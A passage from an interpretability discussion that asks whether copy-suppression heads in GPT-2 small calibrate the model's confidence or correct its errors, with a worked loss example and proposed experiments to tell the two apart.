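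Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads that suppress the right name help GPT-2 small "hedge" against large losses when it is wrong. McGrath and colleagues likewise ask whether suppression recalibrates predictions, so that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model chooses between two words, copies one of them with a margin of 3, and is right 80% of the time. Its average loss is

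0.8 × ln(1 + e⁻³) + 0.2 × ln(1 + e³) = 0.65

The best constant margin is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, which gives a loss of 0.50. A suppressor that lowers the margin from 3 to 1.39 therefore reduces the loss by almost a quarter without changing any answers. If the copying head were ablated, the suppressor would suppress less, which would look like repair. But training would have favoured the suppressor because it moderates confidence, not because it restores a lost signal.

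To check for calibration, researchers can divide all logits by one number, chosen on separate text to minimize the loss. They should choose a separate number for predictions that repeat an earlier word, because a copy suppressor acts mainly on those. If calibration or avoiding repetition explains the whole increase in loss, researchers don't need error correction to explain why the component exists.

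Calibration can look like error correction, because lowering the probability of an overconfident wrong prediction reduces the loss on that token. To tell them apart, researchers can compare cases where the model assigns the copied word the same probability but the word is correct in only some of them. A head that only calibrates should lower that probability by about the same amount in every case, whereas a head that corrects errors should lower it more when the word is wrong.

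A small average effect would not rule out error correction either. If blocking the response raises the loss by 0.5 on one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.0005. Other heads may also compensate for the blocked response and hide its benefit, so researchers should repeat the test with those heads frozen.

The benefit in a finished model may differ from the one that training originally favoured. If the response once protected the model against components that broke during training, blocking it after training might do no harm. Repeating the experiment at earlier checkpoints, especially just after a component breaks, would show whether the response was more useful then.
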